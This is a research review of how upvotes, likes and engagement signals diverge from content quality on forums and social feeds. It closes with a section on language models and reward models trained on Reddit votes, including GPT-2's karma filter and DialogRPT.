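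A bigger limitation is that the method can't assess articles that nobody noticed. Only 1,500 of the about 5,000 articles submitted to Hacker News during the study reached the main ranking. Stoddard cites Gilbert's earlier finding that more than half of the popular images on Reddit had been submitted before and ignored. The strong correlations therefore apply only to articles that had already received a reasonable amount of attention. Stoddard also excluded discussion threads, so the figures may not apply to comments, where replies can change how later readers see a comment.

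Stoddard defines "quality" as the votes an item would get if all items had equal exposure, so even a perfect version of the method couldn't detect voters rewarding the wrong thing. For example, *The Guardian*'s readers would still favour comments that praise Labour even if every comment had the same number of viewers.

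## What voters reward, and how authors adapt

Readers' tastes affect votes no matter how fairly a site distributes attention, and some tastes, such as enjoying attacks on the other side, have little to do with merit. Authors can see which of their comments do well, so those tastes also influence what they write next.

### Agreement and group loyalty

Agreement affects votes even where a community asks for something else. Members of r/unpopularopinion, a Reddit community, are supposed to upvote opinions that really are unpopular, which often means upvoting views they reject. In *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion* (2019), one member complains that people instead upvote opinions they share and believe to be unpopular elsewhere. According to the paper, Reddit's mobile app and redesigned site didn't show the reminder of the voting rules. Successful posts also reached r/all, a page of popular posts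 from across Reddit, where people who had probably never seen the rules could vote on them.

*Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025) reports that members of Reddit communities were more likely to upvote a viewpoint the more strongly they agreed with it. They were also less likely to upvote views that clashed with the community's (an average likelihood rating of 4.93) than views that fitted in (5.63). The gap is modest, but upvotes are anonymous, so fear of other members' reactions can't easily explain it. If people withhold votes from minority views they privately hold, scores will make a community look more united than it is.

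Votes also tend to come from groups of people who vote for each other. In *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior*, Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec examined comments on the news sites CNN, Breitbart (right-wing), IGN (gaming) and Allkpop (Korean entertainment). For each comment with at least ten votes, they checked which voters had voted on each other's comments in the previous 30 days. Upvoters and downvoters had done so less than chance would predict, and least of all when the vote was evenly split. Voters on evenly split comments also formed the clearest camps, upvoting their own side and downvoting the other.

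This pattern is consistent with group loyalty, but people who simply share opinions would also upvote each other often. On CNN, upvotes for a well-liked comment tended to come from several separate groups, while on the other three sites they more often came from one tight group. Fifty upvotes would therefore be better evidence of broad appeal on CNN than on Breitbart.

### Hostility, solidarity and moral language

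The largest effects come from research on politics. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) analysed 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by news organisations and members of the US Congress. People shared posts about the opposing political side roughly twice as often as posts about their own. Each additional word referring to the other side raised the odds of a share by 67%. This effect was about 4.8 times as strong as that of negative emotional language and 6.7 times as strong as that of moral-emotional language (words such as "disgraceful" that express both a moral judgement and a feeling).

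The comparison measures shares of posts by politicians and news organisations, which differ from upvotes on ordinary users' comments. It also can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the events behind it. A post about the other party may spread because of a recent scandal that people would have shared however it was worded. In *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025) tried to get beyond such correlations with 43,932 headlines. They found that negative wording and references to group identity each had an effect, and that the effect of using both was roughly the sum of the two. Hostility towards a group may therefore do well partly because it combines negativity with identity language, each of which works on its own.

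Comments that express group feeling can be popular without being hostile. In *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises*, Marks, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) studied reactions to group threats during the 2024 US presidential campaign and found that solidarity with one's own side also drove engagement. A supportive comment after an attack might get many upvotes and deserve a high score on a rubric that rewards kindness.

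Moral-emotional language also helps political messages spread, but more within ideological groups than between them, according to earlier research reviewed in *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*. An angry moral comment will therefore probably do better in a forum dominated by one side than in a mixed one, even if it is equally well argued.

There is less evidence for other motives. Few sites have anything like Slashdot's "Funny" label, so we usually can't tell whether an upvote reflects amusement or agreement. Readability made little difference at *The Guardian* and on Stack Overflow, so it seems to matter less than Wu and Zhao suspected.

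### Why a reply differs from a like

*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compares what people say they value with what they react to. In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X installed a browser extension that recorded their "For You" feeds and the posts from accounts they followed. They also completed a survey on 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and hedonism. A language model trained on human ratings identified the values each post expressed.

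The researchers then measured which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the For You feed. They compared the results with each user's own ranking of the 19 values using a *rank correlation*, which depends only on the order of the values and is −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other.

The accounts people chose to follow matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The feed's selection from those accounts did not:

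| Posts that users or the feed favoured | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Posts the feed amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |

People mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values, but the posts they replied to showed almost no relation to those values, probably because people often reply to argue. A ranking system that treats every reply as a sign of interest will show people more posts to argue with, and their replies to those posts will seem to confirm that they were interested.

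Only 6.8% of recorded reactions were replies, but X's 2023 formula weighted a predicted reply 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If X still used those weights and the other 93.2% of reactions had all been likes, the replies would have counted for about twice as much as the likes in total (6.8 × 27 = 184, compared with 93.2). Some of the other reactions were reposts, which had a higher weight than likes, so the true ratio of replies to other reactions would have been lower.

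The evidence for this loop is weaker than the evidence that the feed and users' values diverge. The data on users' own reactions cover 961 reactions by 149 people. If 6.8% of those were replies, the reply figures in the table come from about 65 replies, split between two parties. Epstein and colleagues say future research must test the mechanism causally.

The feed could also have produced the gap between the parties without learning what individual users argue about. It tended to amplify posts expressing support for tradition, rule-following and social stability, and to demote posts expressing care for others or concern for nature. The same tilt in everyone's feed would probably suit Republicans better than Democrats. In a replication, the correlation between users' values and what the feed amplified was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans.

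Most reactions in the research were likes and reposts, which went mainly to posts that matched users' values. Some accounts go further than the data, including Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), which reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The research also measured the values in posts, not how angry the posts made people.

X didn't respond to 404 Media's request for comment for *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, largely accepted the explanation. He wrote that "the largest contributor of seeing ragebait was the reply predictor", but that this was no longer true. He said X had given predicted replies to friends' posts a "15x boost" the previous month, and that this had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude.

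Bier offered no data for the reduction, and his description doesn't quite match the code X had released five days earlier. In that code, the bonus for users who follow each other adds 15 to the weight on a reply, which makes the weight only four times as large. The change would put more friends' posts ahead of strangers' posts, but it wouldn't help the system distinguish friendly replies from angry ones.

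### How authors learn from likes

Psychologists use *reward learning* to describe how people come to repeat whatever has brought them more reward than they expected. A simple model updates the expectation after each attempt:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (likes received − old expectation)

Suppose an author expects ten likes for either a joke or a careful comment, and has a learning rate of 0.2. If her next joke gets 30 likes, she will expect 14 for the one after. If her next careful comment gets six likes, she will expect 9.2 for the one after that. She now has a reason to write more jokes, even if she never consciously decides to chase likes. In this model, the same 30 likes would have no effect on an author who already expected 30.

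*A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* reports that reward learning models could account for behaviour in four large online datasets. In an experiment, changing how often people received rewards also changed how long they waited before posting. This is good evidence that likes affect when people post, but an author could post more often without changing what she writes.

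Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues studied moral outrage in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), using 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users and two experiments with a total of 240 people. Users who got positive feedback for expressing outrage became more likely to express it again. The tweets alone can't show that the feedback caused this, since a shocking news story could bring likes for outrage one day and cause more outrage the next. The experiments make that explanation less convincing, though they were much smaller.

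People also pick up outrage from those around them, whatever feedback they get themselves. The British Psychological Society's *“Liking” outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future* calls this norm learning. It may explain why likes and shares had less effect on members of ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was already common, than on members of moderate ones. Molly Crockett, one of the researchers, told Yale Alumni Magazine that the stronger effect on moderates "suggests how moderate groups can become radicalized". That is plausible, but showing it would require following whole groups long enough to see them change.

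More outrage doesn't necessarily mean lower quality. An angry comment can be correct, and Crockett also points out that outrage plays a crucial role in social and political change. But an author who learns from likes may express outrage because it is popular, whether or not the subject deserves it.

Ceylan and Wood (2026), in *From likes to trusts*, similarly argue that users learn from likes to share whatever gets attention, even though surveys indicate that they value accurate information. With repetition, this can become a habit. If so, authors might keep posting this way for some time after a site stopped rewarding it.

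### What happens after a downvote

Cheng and colleagues studied 42 million comments and 140 million votes from the four news sites, and found that authors whose comments were badly received went on to post more, and that their later comments were worse. This is the opposite of what we would expect if authors respond to rewards, since downvotes should then discourage bad comments.

The researchers took comments with at least ten votes and classed the quarter with the lowest share of upvotes on each site as negatively evaluated. The cut-off was 73% on CNN and 96% on Breitbart, so a Breitbart comment that 95% of voters upvoted could count as negatively evaluated.

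The researchers then paired authors who had written comments of similar estimated quality, one well received and the other badly received. The authors in each pair also had similar comment lengths, numbers of past posts and past shares of upvotes. CNN alone provided 35,640 pairs. Because the authors looked alike before the votes, the researchers attributed later differences between them to the votes.

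Authors posted about 30% more often than before after negative feedback, and 20% more often after positive feedback. Those who got no votes posted 15% less often and were the most likely to leave. Attention of either kind therefore seems to encourage people to post. Downvoted authors also downvoted others more in the following week.

Text quality fell slightly but consistently after negative feedback and didn't reliably change after positive feedback. Arguments between particular users can't fully explain this, because the effect continued in other threads and mostly different people voted on each new comment.

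The main criticism concerns how the researchers measured quality. They trained a model to predict a comment's share of upvotes from its text alone, and used that prediction as the measure. They couldn't rely on later votes, because voters seemed to hold grudges. After a badly received comment on CNN, the author's next comments in the same thread got a share of upvotes 48 percentage points lower than the model predicted.

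A model trained on votes learns to predict what voters like. On a conservative site, it could learn that phrases favoured by liberals attract downvotes, even in well-argued comments. If a downvoted liberal returned and defended his politics more openly, the model might rate his new comments as lower in quality when they were only less popular. The model also used pairs of adjacent words, which indicate a comment's subject and style much better than the soundness of its reasoning.

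Cheng and colleagues checked the model against people. Ten crowd workers labelled each of 171 comments as good or bad without seeing who wrote it. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.50 with the model's predictions, but only 0.35 with the real share of upvotes. The predictions had a correlation of just 0.22 with the share of upvotes. Noisy votes can produce this pattern even when the model was trained on them. A single comment's score includes luck and the author's reputation, and a model that uses only the text can average these out over millions of comments.

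The check gives the measure some support. But a correlation of 0.50 leaves three quarters of the variation in the raters' judgements unexplained, and 171 comments are too few to rule out a political bias in the rest.

Another weakness is that the researchers matched authors on their past votes but not on the quality of their past writing. If the downvoted authors usually wrote worse comments than their matches, the comment that got them into the sample may have been unusually good for them, and the later decline may just be a return to normal. The finding that they posted more is firmer, because the researchers simply counted comments and used the model only to choose the pairs.

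### Ranking as selection

Popular styles can also spread without any author changing how they write. Suppose a site has 100 authors whose comments get votes, up or down, and 100 whose comments get none. If 5% of the first group and 15% of the second leave each month, about 54 and 14 will remain after a year. The first group's share of the site's authors will have risen from half to almost four fifths.

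In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that researchers should treat ranking by engagement as a "selection environment" in which some messages are rewarded, people learn what spreads, and what is available to read gradually changes. He uses this to explain why research on feeds can look contradictory. Changes to Facebook and Instagram feeds during the 2020 US election had no measurable effect on several political attitudes over three months, while a later experiment on X did shift some opinions. A feed could change what people write even if it never persuaded its readers.

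Most experiments of this kind would miss such a change. If researchers alter the feeds of a small group for three months, authors will keep writing for everyone else, and the group will choose from the same supply of posts. This gap in the experiments is a reason to look for the effect, but it doesn't show how large the effect is. Clementson's article is a commentary, and Brady and colleagues provide more direct evidence that feedback changes what people write.

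Selection can also favour good comments. People in Facebook's experiment wrote better responses with social feedback, and Stack Overflow's voting rules give authors a reason to take care. The author in the reward-learning example would have learned to write careful comments if those had got the 30 likes.

Commenters on the news sites may have been able to learn especially little from upvotes, because between 82% and 95% of all votes there were positive. Cheng and colleagues also suggest that feedback might have a stronger effect when it comes from an authority the author trusts, which would include an editor who picks comments. *Something's Brewing! Early Prediction of Controversy-causing Posts from Discussion Features* (2019) notes that the meaning of a vote varies between Reddit communities and even between users, so results from four news sites may not apply elsewhere.

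Downvotes can protect readers even if they don't lead authors to write better comments. Suppose a downvoted author posts 30% more often, but each comment reaches half as many people because the site ranks it lower. Total views of his comments still fall by 35% (1.3 × 0.5 = 0.65). One interviewee in *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion* thinks downvotes do a good job of keeping out posts that advocate murder and call it an unpopular opinion.

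The same protection can work against legitimate disagreement. *Understanding Online Discussion Across Difference* (2024), which examines debates about guns on Reddit, describes downvotes as a direct way for a community to respond to offensive content, but warns that they can also set off hostile exchanges, discourage people from talking across political lines and leave a community hearing mostly from its own side. A gun owner who posts a polite objection in a gun-control forum may get the same score of −20 as someone who posts an insult, and he can't tell from the score whether to change his tone or keep his opinion to himself.

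## What happens when a ranking system optimises popularity

Most readers see only the posts at the top of a ranking, so popularity needs to be a good guide to quality among those posts. A measure can be a fairly good guide to quality across all posts and still be a poor one among the top-ranked posts.

### The most popular of 1,000 posts

Suppose every post has a quality, U, and a level of provocation, N, which stands for anything that attracts votes without making the post better. We measure both in standard deviations from the average, so an average post scores 0 and only about 2% of posts score above 2. The two are independent, which means that a post's provocation tells us nothing about its quality. Popularity combines them:

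V = 0.5U + 0.866N

These weights give V a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation with quality of 0.5, higher than the 0.35 that Cheng and colleagues found between vote shares and crowd workers' ratings on news sites. Popularity is therefore a useful guide to quality on average. Posts in the more popular half have an average quality of 0.40, compared with −0.40 in the other half.

If the site features the most popular of 1,000 posts, that post's popularity will be about 3.24. A post with popularity V has an expected quality of 0.5V and an expected provocation of 0.866V, so the featured post should score about 1.62 on quality and 2.81 on provocation. A quality score of 1.62 is higher than that of about 95% of posts, but the best of the 1,000 would score about 3.24.

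Whether featuring it does any good depends on how much harm provocation does. If a unit of provocation costs as much as a unit of quality is worth, the post's net value is 1.62 − 2.81 = −1.19. A post chosen at random would have an average net value of 0, so the site would do better to ignore the votes. Choosing from more posts makes the result worse:

| Posts to choose from | Popularity of the top post | Expected quality | Expected provocation | Net value |
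|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 1.33 | −0.56 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 2.17 | −0.92 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 2.81 | −1.19 |

If provocation costs only half as much, the top post of 1,000 has a net value of +0.22. The break-even cost is about 0.58.

With equal harms, more popular posts are worse on balance throughout the list, and the damage is greatest at the top. Popular posts do tend to be of higher quality, so a site that checked only for that could easily miss the damage. If mild provocation were harmless and extreme provocation did serious damage, popularity would instead be a good guide to most posts and fail only at the top.

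The result also depends on the assumption that quality and provocation are independent. If better posts tend to be calmer, with a correlation of −0.5, the expected quality of the top post falls from 1.62 to 0.29. If better posts tend to be more provocative, with a correlation of +0.5, it rises to 2.53.

### Heavy tails

The model also assumes that quality and provocation follow bell curves, in which extreme values are very rare. Extreme values are much more common in a *heavy-tailed* distribution. Suppose two of the 1,000 posts contain something so shocking that it raises their provocation by 10 units. One of them would almost certainly rank first, and its expected quality would be only 0.28. The correlation between popularity and quality across all posts would fall only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.47.

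In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) model a measure as the true goal plus an independent error, and prove results about how the measure correlates with the goal among the highest-scoring options. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, this correlation shrinks towards zero, but very slowly. If the goal has an upper limit and the error follows a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution, the correlation turns negative. In that case, as selection gets stricter, the average quality of the chosen options rises at first and then falls back to that of a random choice.

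In the power-law case, safely selecting only the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995 between the measure and the goal. No measure of comment quality comes close to that. But if quality has a much heavier tail than the error, the measure becomes very reliable for the top-ranked comments. A forum where the most extraordinary posts are brilliant explanations could therefore rank by popularity more safely than one where they are outrageous. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to goals and errors that aren't independent.

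El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the system recommends. They tested 100,000 recommendation algorithms with a measure that underestimated this drift. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction, but the algorithm that scored highest on it had a real satisfaction score of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best one available. The simulation is very simple, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't present it as strong evidence about real platforms.

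*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence from real platforms, drawing on public sources and a workshop of researchers and platform staff. An internal Facebook analysis found that users were more likely than average to call posts with very high reach "bad for the world", especially those in the top 1–2%. Between 60% and 80% of the most-viewed posts that Facebook listed in 2021 and 2022 failed basic checks, for example because the account was anonymous or the content was copied. But Facebook's system had already ranked these posts, so they don't directly show how quality and popularity are related among all posts.

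### Goodhart's law and its variants

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. People now use *Goodhart's law* for many different failures, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort into four types. Each can occur on a discussion site:

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
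|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also selects for the errors that raised them | The top post got there partly through provocation or early luck |
| Extremal | The measure works in the usual range but not at extreme values | Ten replies suggest an interesting comment, but 1,000 suggest a fight |
| Causal | The site's own action breaks the link between the measure and the goal | Good comments tend to be longer, so the site sets a minimum length and gets padding |
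| Adversarial | Other people exploit the measure for their own purposes | A group of friends upvote everything they post |

The top post in the model is an example of the regressional variant. Manheim and Garrabrant say this variant is unavoidable with any inexact measure, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest to beat, by using Bayesian statistics. Both are right in a sense. Someone who knows the weights in the model can correctly expect the top post to have a quality of 1.62 instead of 3.24. But the same correction applies to every post, so the most popular post still ranks first. To change the order, the site would need separate information about provocation or quality.

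*Embedded Agency* describes the extremal variant as harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply outside the observed range. A site might have years of data on threads with up to 100 replies and learn little from it about a thread with 5,000.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses length to explain the causal variant of Goodhart's law. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so length can be a sign of quality. But a system that selects for length gets longer answers that are no better.

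Adversarial failures require someone with a motive to exploit the ranking system. In 2019 Facebook found that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran many of the most popular pages and groups for African American, Christian and Native American users. The operators' main tactic, according to Cunningham and colleagues, was to copy and repost content that had already attracted a lot of engagement.

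A site can also create adversaries by offering rewards. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a *cobra effect*, after a story that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. If a forum gave members points for reporting spam, some might post spam from second accounts so they could report it.

### When people click on things they don't want

In the cases so far, popularity has failed because it reflects something besides quality. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a problem that can arise even when a platform only wants to make its users happy. They compare the platform to a host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest finish it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have eaten them while hoping someone would take the bowl away.

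In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a considered side. The considered side decides whether to visit and gets some benefit from each post until it loses interest. The impulsive side reacts to the post on the screen, and if the post appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one whether or not the considered side wants to leave. The expected results of a visit are

number of posts viewed = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

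net benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

Here q is the chance that the considered side is still interested after each post, and p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness", is the chance that a post triggers the impulse to continue. v is the value of a post to an interested user, and W is the value of spending the same time elsewhere.

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9. The user stays interested for an average of ten posts and gains 0.5 from each. After that, every extra post costs 1 in wasted time. The platform can increase moreishness, with these results:

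| Moreishness (p) | Posts viewed | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a visit would leave the user worse off, so the user, on reflection, stops visiting. The platform sees engagement rise steadily until the user suddenly quits. If the platform can change only moreishness, the level that maximises engagement leaves the user with no net benefit.

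The platform could instead have held the user's interest for longer. If q rises to about 0.93, the user again views 14 posts, but the net benefit is 7 rather than 1. The platform can't use the length of the visit to distinguish the two cases.

If more moreish posts are also more valuable, some increase in moreishness can help the user, although the level that maximises engagement is still too high. The model assumes that users can predict how much they will get out of a visit, and it treats the wishes of their considered side as their real ones. People might reasonably object that they also value an unplanned hour of silly jokes.

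### Treating engagement as a measurement

A platform could still use engagement, but only as evidence of whether a user valued something. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli and colleagues treat value as a *latent variable*, something that researchers can't observe but can estimate from its effects, as psychologists do with personality. The ranking would then maximise

probability that the user values the item, given everything the user did with it

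To estimate this, the platform needs an *anchor*, an action whose meaning it assumes. Milli and colleagues chose Twitter's "See less often" button and assumed that nobody who pressed it valued the tweet. They also specified which actions depend on others. For example, a user has to open a tweet before replying to it. They then fitted the model to three days of data on notifications that recommended tweets.

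The model started from a 50% chance that a user valued a tweet. A click on the tweet raised this to 65%, a click on a link in it to 84%, and a reply to 93%. A retweet was stronger evidence still. These numbers depend heavily on the model's assumptions. People often open a tweet before they press "See less often", and when the researchers left that connection out of the model, the figure for a click on the tweet fell to 32%.

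The high figure for replies is hard to reconcile with Epstein and colleagues' finding that people's replies had almost no relation to their values. One possible reason is that people rarely press "See less often" on a tweet they are arguing with. The anchor would then leave out the cases in which a reply is a bad sign.

Milli and colleagues checked whether the estimates formed a sensible pattern, and they recommend other tests too. A platform could check whether the estimates predict users' survey answers, and whether more people complain or quit after it starts ranking by the estimates.

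### The Twitter audit

Another team led by Milli asked Twitter users directly whether they wanted what the site showed them (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). The team recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each user's personalised timeline while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed.

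Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets, in random order. For each tweet, they rated the emotions the author expressed and the emotions they felt themselves, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If the tweet was political, they also rated how partisan it was, whether it expressed hostility to an opposing group, and how it made them feel about each side. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan.

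The table shows how the personalised timeline differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to an opposing political group | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
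| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the tweets in the personalised timeline overall, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological timeline. The extra anger therefore can't come only from users following angry people or wanting angrier political tweets than the chronological timeline showed. The results were similar when GPT-4, rather than the participants, rated the tweets' content.

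Milli and colleagues also simulated a timeline based on stated preferences. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not, then kept the ten highest-scoring of about 20. The simulated timeline was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's.

Ranking by readers' stated preferences made the timeline less partisan, but almost entirely by removing tweets from the other side. It also reduced hostility towards the reader's own side, but left hostility towards the other side about the same. Ranking this way may therefore make a timeline more pleasant but also fill it with more like-minded content. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility greatly reduced hostile content without this drawback.

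Nobody used the simulated timeline, and a real platform could choose from far more than 20 tweets, including more civil ones from the other side. A live test is a better way to find out how people would respond. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Chhabra, De and Duskin, 2026) tested alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit.

The audit compared whole timelines, so it can't show which part of Twitter's system favoured angry tweets. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. The audit also recorded immediate reactions, which may not last.

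The audit's data also predate X's current ranking system, which dropped all hand-designed features, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The new system still learns from likes, replies and shares, so it could have the same problem, but we can't tell from the audit how large the problem is now.

### The defence of engagement

The main argument for engagement ranking is that it makes people use platforms more. In 2020 Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed, and over three months these users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. Cunningham and colleagues report that in longer experiments of this kind on several platforms, the effects on time spent and retention (whether people keep coming back) lasted for months or years.

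Kalra (2025) found an even larger effect in an experiment with 8 million users of a TikTok-like platform in India. Replacing the ranking with random posts reduced exposure to toxic content by 27%, but also reduced use of the platform by 35%.

Defenders can also argue that clicks reveal wants that people won't admit to. Someone may say in a survey that he wants serious analysis and then spend the evening reading about celebrity divorces, and the survey answer isn't necessarily the true one. Workshop participants reported that people answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry and whether it would anger others.

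Because surveys reach few users, platforms have to predict most of the answers. One platform said its predictions typically correlated with the real answers at only about 0.2. Switching to chronological order isn't an obvious improvement either. In the 2020 experiments, it raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, probably because the usual rankings also included measures of quality.

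These are good reasons to keep using engagement data, but they don't show that more engagement means happier users. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people keep returning as long as a visit is worth even slightly more than the alternative. Retention would therefore show that the net benefit is above zero, but not how large it is.

Short-term engagement can even be a poor guide to retention. Facebook removed some of the quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month they were more active than other users, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. YouTube saw the reverse when it demoted "trashy" videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above that of a comparison group. A company that judged either change by a two-week test would probably have made the wrong decision, even if it cared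 only about keeping its users.

A platform can send surveys to a random sample of users, whereas clicks overrepresent the small share of users who produce most of the engagement. People who leave their settings unchanged also aren't necessarily content with them. When Meta let people choose to hide like counts, 0.72% did, but when it hid them by default, 35% left them hidden.

### Hiding toxic posts

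The best way to test whether engagement shows what people want would be to change what they see and measure both their behaviour and their welfare. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that come close to this.

In the first experiment, 742 people installed a browser extension that recorded their use of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For six weeks, the extension hid text from a randomly chosen group if a classifier predicted that more than 30% of people would call it toxic. This removed about 7% of posts, comments and replies, and reduced the average toxicity of what the group saw by 73%.

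Hiding toxic content reduced engagement slightly, by 0.054 standard deviations on an index of time spent, posts viewed, reactions and similar measures. Time on Facebook fell by 9%, or 1.3 minutes a day, and people saw 27% fewer advertisements there. They also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, especially other social media such as Reddit. A platform that hides toxic content could therefore lose some of its users' time to competitors that don't.

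The average toxicity of people's own posts and comments also fell, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. Less toxic posts benefit other users, but the clicks of the people who wrote them would not measure that benefit.

People may have used the sites less because the extension had removed something they enjoyed. The second experiment tested this with 4,120 people, some of whom saw more toxic posts than others. Those who saw more were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an increase of 18%. The researchers also asked participants for the smallest payment they would accept to read similar posts in future, which is harder to dismiss than a survey answer about what posts they like.

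Participants seemed to want more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one, though the evidence was only suggestive, and they found the hateful post less entertaining. Swearing, another form of toxicity, didn't significantly change the amount they wanted, and they found a post with swearing more entertaining than a cleaner version. A ranking system that counts clicks on the comments would treat interest in both posts as the same kind of success, but only the hateful one seems to have left readers worse off.

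## Language models trained on upvotes and user ratings

A ranking system can only choose among existing posts, while a language model trained on votes can write new text in whatever style got votes before. A gap between popularity and quality can therefore affect every answer the model gives. Developers have used votes to choose a model's training text, to label one answer as better than another, and to reward a chatbot for replies its users liked.

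### Upvotes as a filter

OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early text generator, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Radford, Wu and colleagues explain in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that large web archives contained a lot of unintelligible text, and that filtering them by hand would have been exceptionally expensive. They instead collected pages from Reddit links with at least 3 karma (points from votes). This produced 45 million links, which they reduced to slightly over 8 million documents by removing duplicates and cleaning the text.

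OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes the 3-point threshold as a rough sign that other users found a link interesting, "whether educational or funny". The filter was very loose, since a link with 3 points qualified just as one with 30,000 did, and GPT-2 was trained only to predict the next word, not the score. Goodhart's law is a smaller problem here than at the top of a ranking, because the filter didn't favour the most popular pages. Its main drawback was probably that it left out good pages nobody on Reddit had noticed.

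### Learning which answer scored higher

Votes have more influence when they tell a model which of two texts is better. Developers first train a reward model, which gives each text a score, r. They then train a language model to write answers that get high scores. The reward model learns from pairs of texts, by minimising

loss = −log σ(r(better) − r(worse))

The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x) turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that the "better" text is preferred. Equal scores give a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.69. If the better text scores 2 points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

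When the more upvoted text in each training pair is labeled "better", the reward model learns to predict which text got more upvotes, whatever the reason. Suppose jokes get more upvotes than careful answers in 70% of pairs. The average loss is lowest when the model scores jokes 0.85 higher, because the logistic function σ(0.85) is about 0.7. This gap is the same whether voters preferred the jokes or liked both equally but usually saw the jokes first.

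More data helps only with random errors. Suppose careful answers would win 90% of fair comparisons, a score gap of 2.20. If random errors reverse one label in five, careful answers win 74% and the gap shrinks to 1.05, but they still score higher. A consistent bias toward jokes could put jokes ahead, and another million pairs with the same bias wouldn't correct the order.

### What DialogRPT could and couldn't correct

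In *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to remove some of these distortions. They trained their system, DialogRPT, to predict upvotes, using the pairwise loss on 40.7 million pairs of Reddit replies. The two replies in a pair had to answer the same comment, appear within an hour of each other and differ in net score by more than a set minimum.

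Comparing replies to the same comment stops a busy thread from making an ordinary reply look good. The one-hour limit reduces the advantage of being posted early, and the minimum vote difference excludes pairs that a few chance votes might have decided.

On test pairs from a later year, DialogRPT picked the higher-scoring reply 68.3% of the time, compared with 53.1% for a method that used only length and 57.1% for one that scored individual words. DialogRPT had therefore learned something beyond length and vocabulary. In response to the comment "I love NLP!" (natural language processing), it scored "Me too!" at 0.17 and an offer of a free textbook at 0.61. The offer is more useful if the book is good, but DialogRPT can't check that because its only input is the conversation.

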